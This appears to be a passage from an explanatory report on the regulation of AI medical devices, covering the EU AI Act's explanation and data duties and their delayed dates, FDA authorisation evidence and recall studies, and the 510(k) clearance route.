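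Article 86 is the only article of the EU AI Act that gives patients a right to an explanation, and it leaves out most diagnostic networks. It covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare or triaging emergency patients. A woman flagged by a breast-screening network would normally have no claim under it. Where the article does apply, the hospital has to explain the decision and the system's part in it, but it could do so without knowing how the network computed its score.

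The Act requires more than a statement of purpose to address patients unlike those in the training data. Article 10 requires training data to reflect the setting where the manufacturer intends the system to be used. Article 26 makes hospitals responsible for ensuring that the input data they control are relevant. A hospital that used a network built for adults on children's X-rays could therefore also be at fault.

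These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The Act generally exempts systems on sale by then unless their design changes significantly, so older networks could remain in use without meeting Articles 13 and 14.

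In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different section of the Act's product list. If the EU adopts this proposal, Articles 13 and 14 would no longer bind device makers directly, but the Commission would have to take them into account when writing detailed rules under device law. Until then, the date remains 2 August 2028.

### The evidence behind authorised devices

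The FDA has rarely based its authorisation of AI devices on evidence that patients do better. Lunde and colleagues checked the 1,357 AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025, searching the agency's public summaries for trial registrations and PubMed for outcome studies.

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
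| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Outcomes that matter to patients | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health, nine reported results by subgroup, and only three reported them by race or ethnicity. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials. The study's abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its table lists four as retrospective.

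The census probably undercounts the evidence, because it could miss unregistered company studies and trials that hospitals began after authorisation. It also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show that AI devices have weaker evidence than others.

Companies tested more than the 2.5% might suggest. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices authorised by August 2024 and found reports of a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%). Such a study may do no more than compare a network's readings with a reference diagnosis, and it need not appear in a trial registry.

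Ren and colleagues then looked at recalls, which affected 43 devices (4.8%).

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of those with one, but adjusting for other characteristics made the gap much smaller. For a typical radiology device that includes hardware, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and both estimates were very uncertain. For devices with missing information, the hazard of recall was 1.39 times as high as for those with a study, with an uncertainty range of 0.84 to 3.52. The researchers counted this as an increased risk under a lenient standard, which required an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

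Part of the original gap may come from hardware. Products that combined software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. The statistical method is also designed to shrink weak associations, so it could understate a real effect of missing studies. There were only 43 recalls, which is too few to settle the question.

Recalls are also a poor measure of wrong predictions, since some of the reported faults were electrical or mechanical. The most common problem recorded for the recalled devices, affecting 12 of them, was use that the manufacturer did not expect. That might include use on unsuitable patients as well as simple operating mistakes. A network that misses untreated collapsed lungs gives no error message, and its maker may never have a reason to recall it.

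### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

Most AI devices reached the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, in intended use, technology and tested performance. This route often requires no clinical trial. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk take the de novo route, and high-risk devices need premarket approval with clinical evidence.

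Supporters of the 510(k) route can point out that it still requires performance tests and avoids repeating expensive trials for similar products. Lunde and colleagues, who criticise the route, accept that software changes so quickly that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. Sandalow and colleagues report that some companies have dropped promising tools because of the cost and complexity of authorisation. For a disease such as diabetic retinopathy, where early detection is proven to help, a good accuracy study is also reasonable evidence that patients will benefit.

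Lunde and colleagues object mainly that gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next. If reviewers accept each new device whose sensitivity is no more than two percentage points below its predecessor's, the fifth device after the original could be ten percentage points less sensitive than the original, even though reviewers found each device similar to the one before it.

Similarity to an earlier product is a weaker guide for neural networks than for simpler equipment, because two networks with the same purpose and design can learn different things from different patients. The seven eye-screening algorithms tested on American veterans differed widely in sensitivity, although they performed the same task on the same photographs. A 510(k) review can catch such differences only if it includes a test of the new network on suitable patients, so the quality of that test matters far more than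 the network's resemblance to an earlier product.

Lunde and colleagues propose gathering more evidence in three stages: tests on diverse existing data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial afterwards that measures the health of at least 2,000 patients. The first two stages would address many of the failures described in earlier sections, but 2,000 patients is too few for rare outcomes. At the rate seen with standard screening in MASAI, a trial with 1,000 women in each group would have, on average, only about two interval cancers per group, and even MASAI was too small to show whether AI reduced them.

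Routine monitoring could cover many more patients. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has told the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after they enter use, while some stakeholders think its existing powers are enough. The agency would have to do any extra monitoring with fewer staff. Its workforce in September 2025 was nearly 15% below the 2023 level, according to Sandalow and colleagues.
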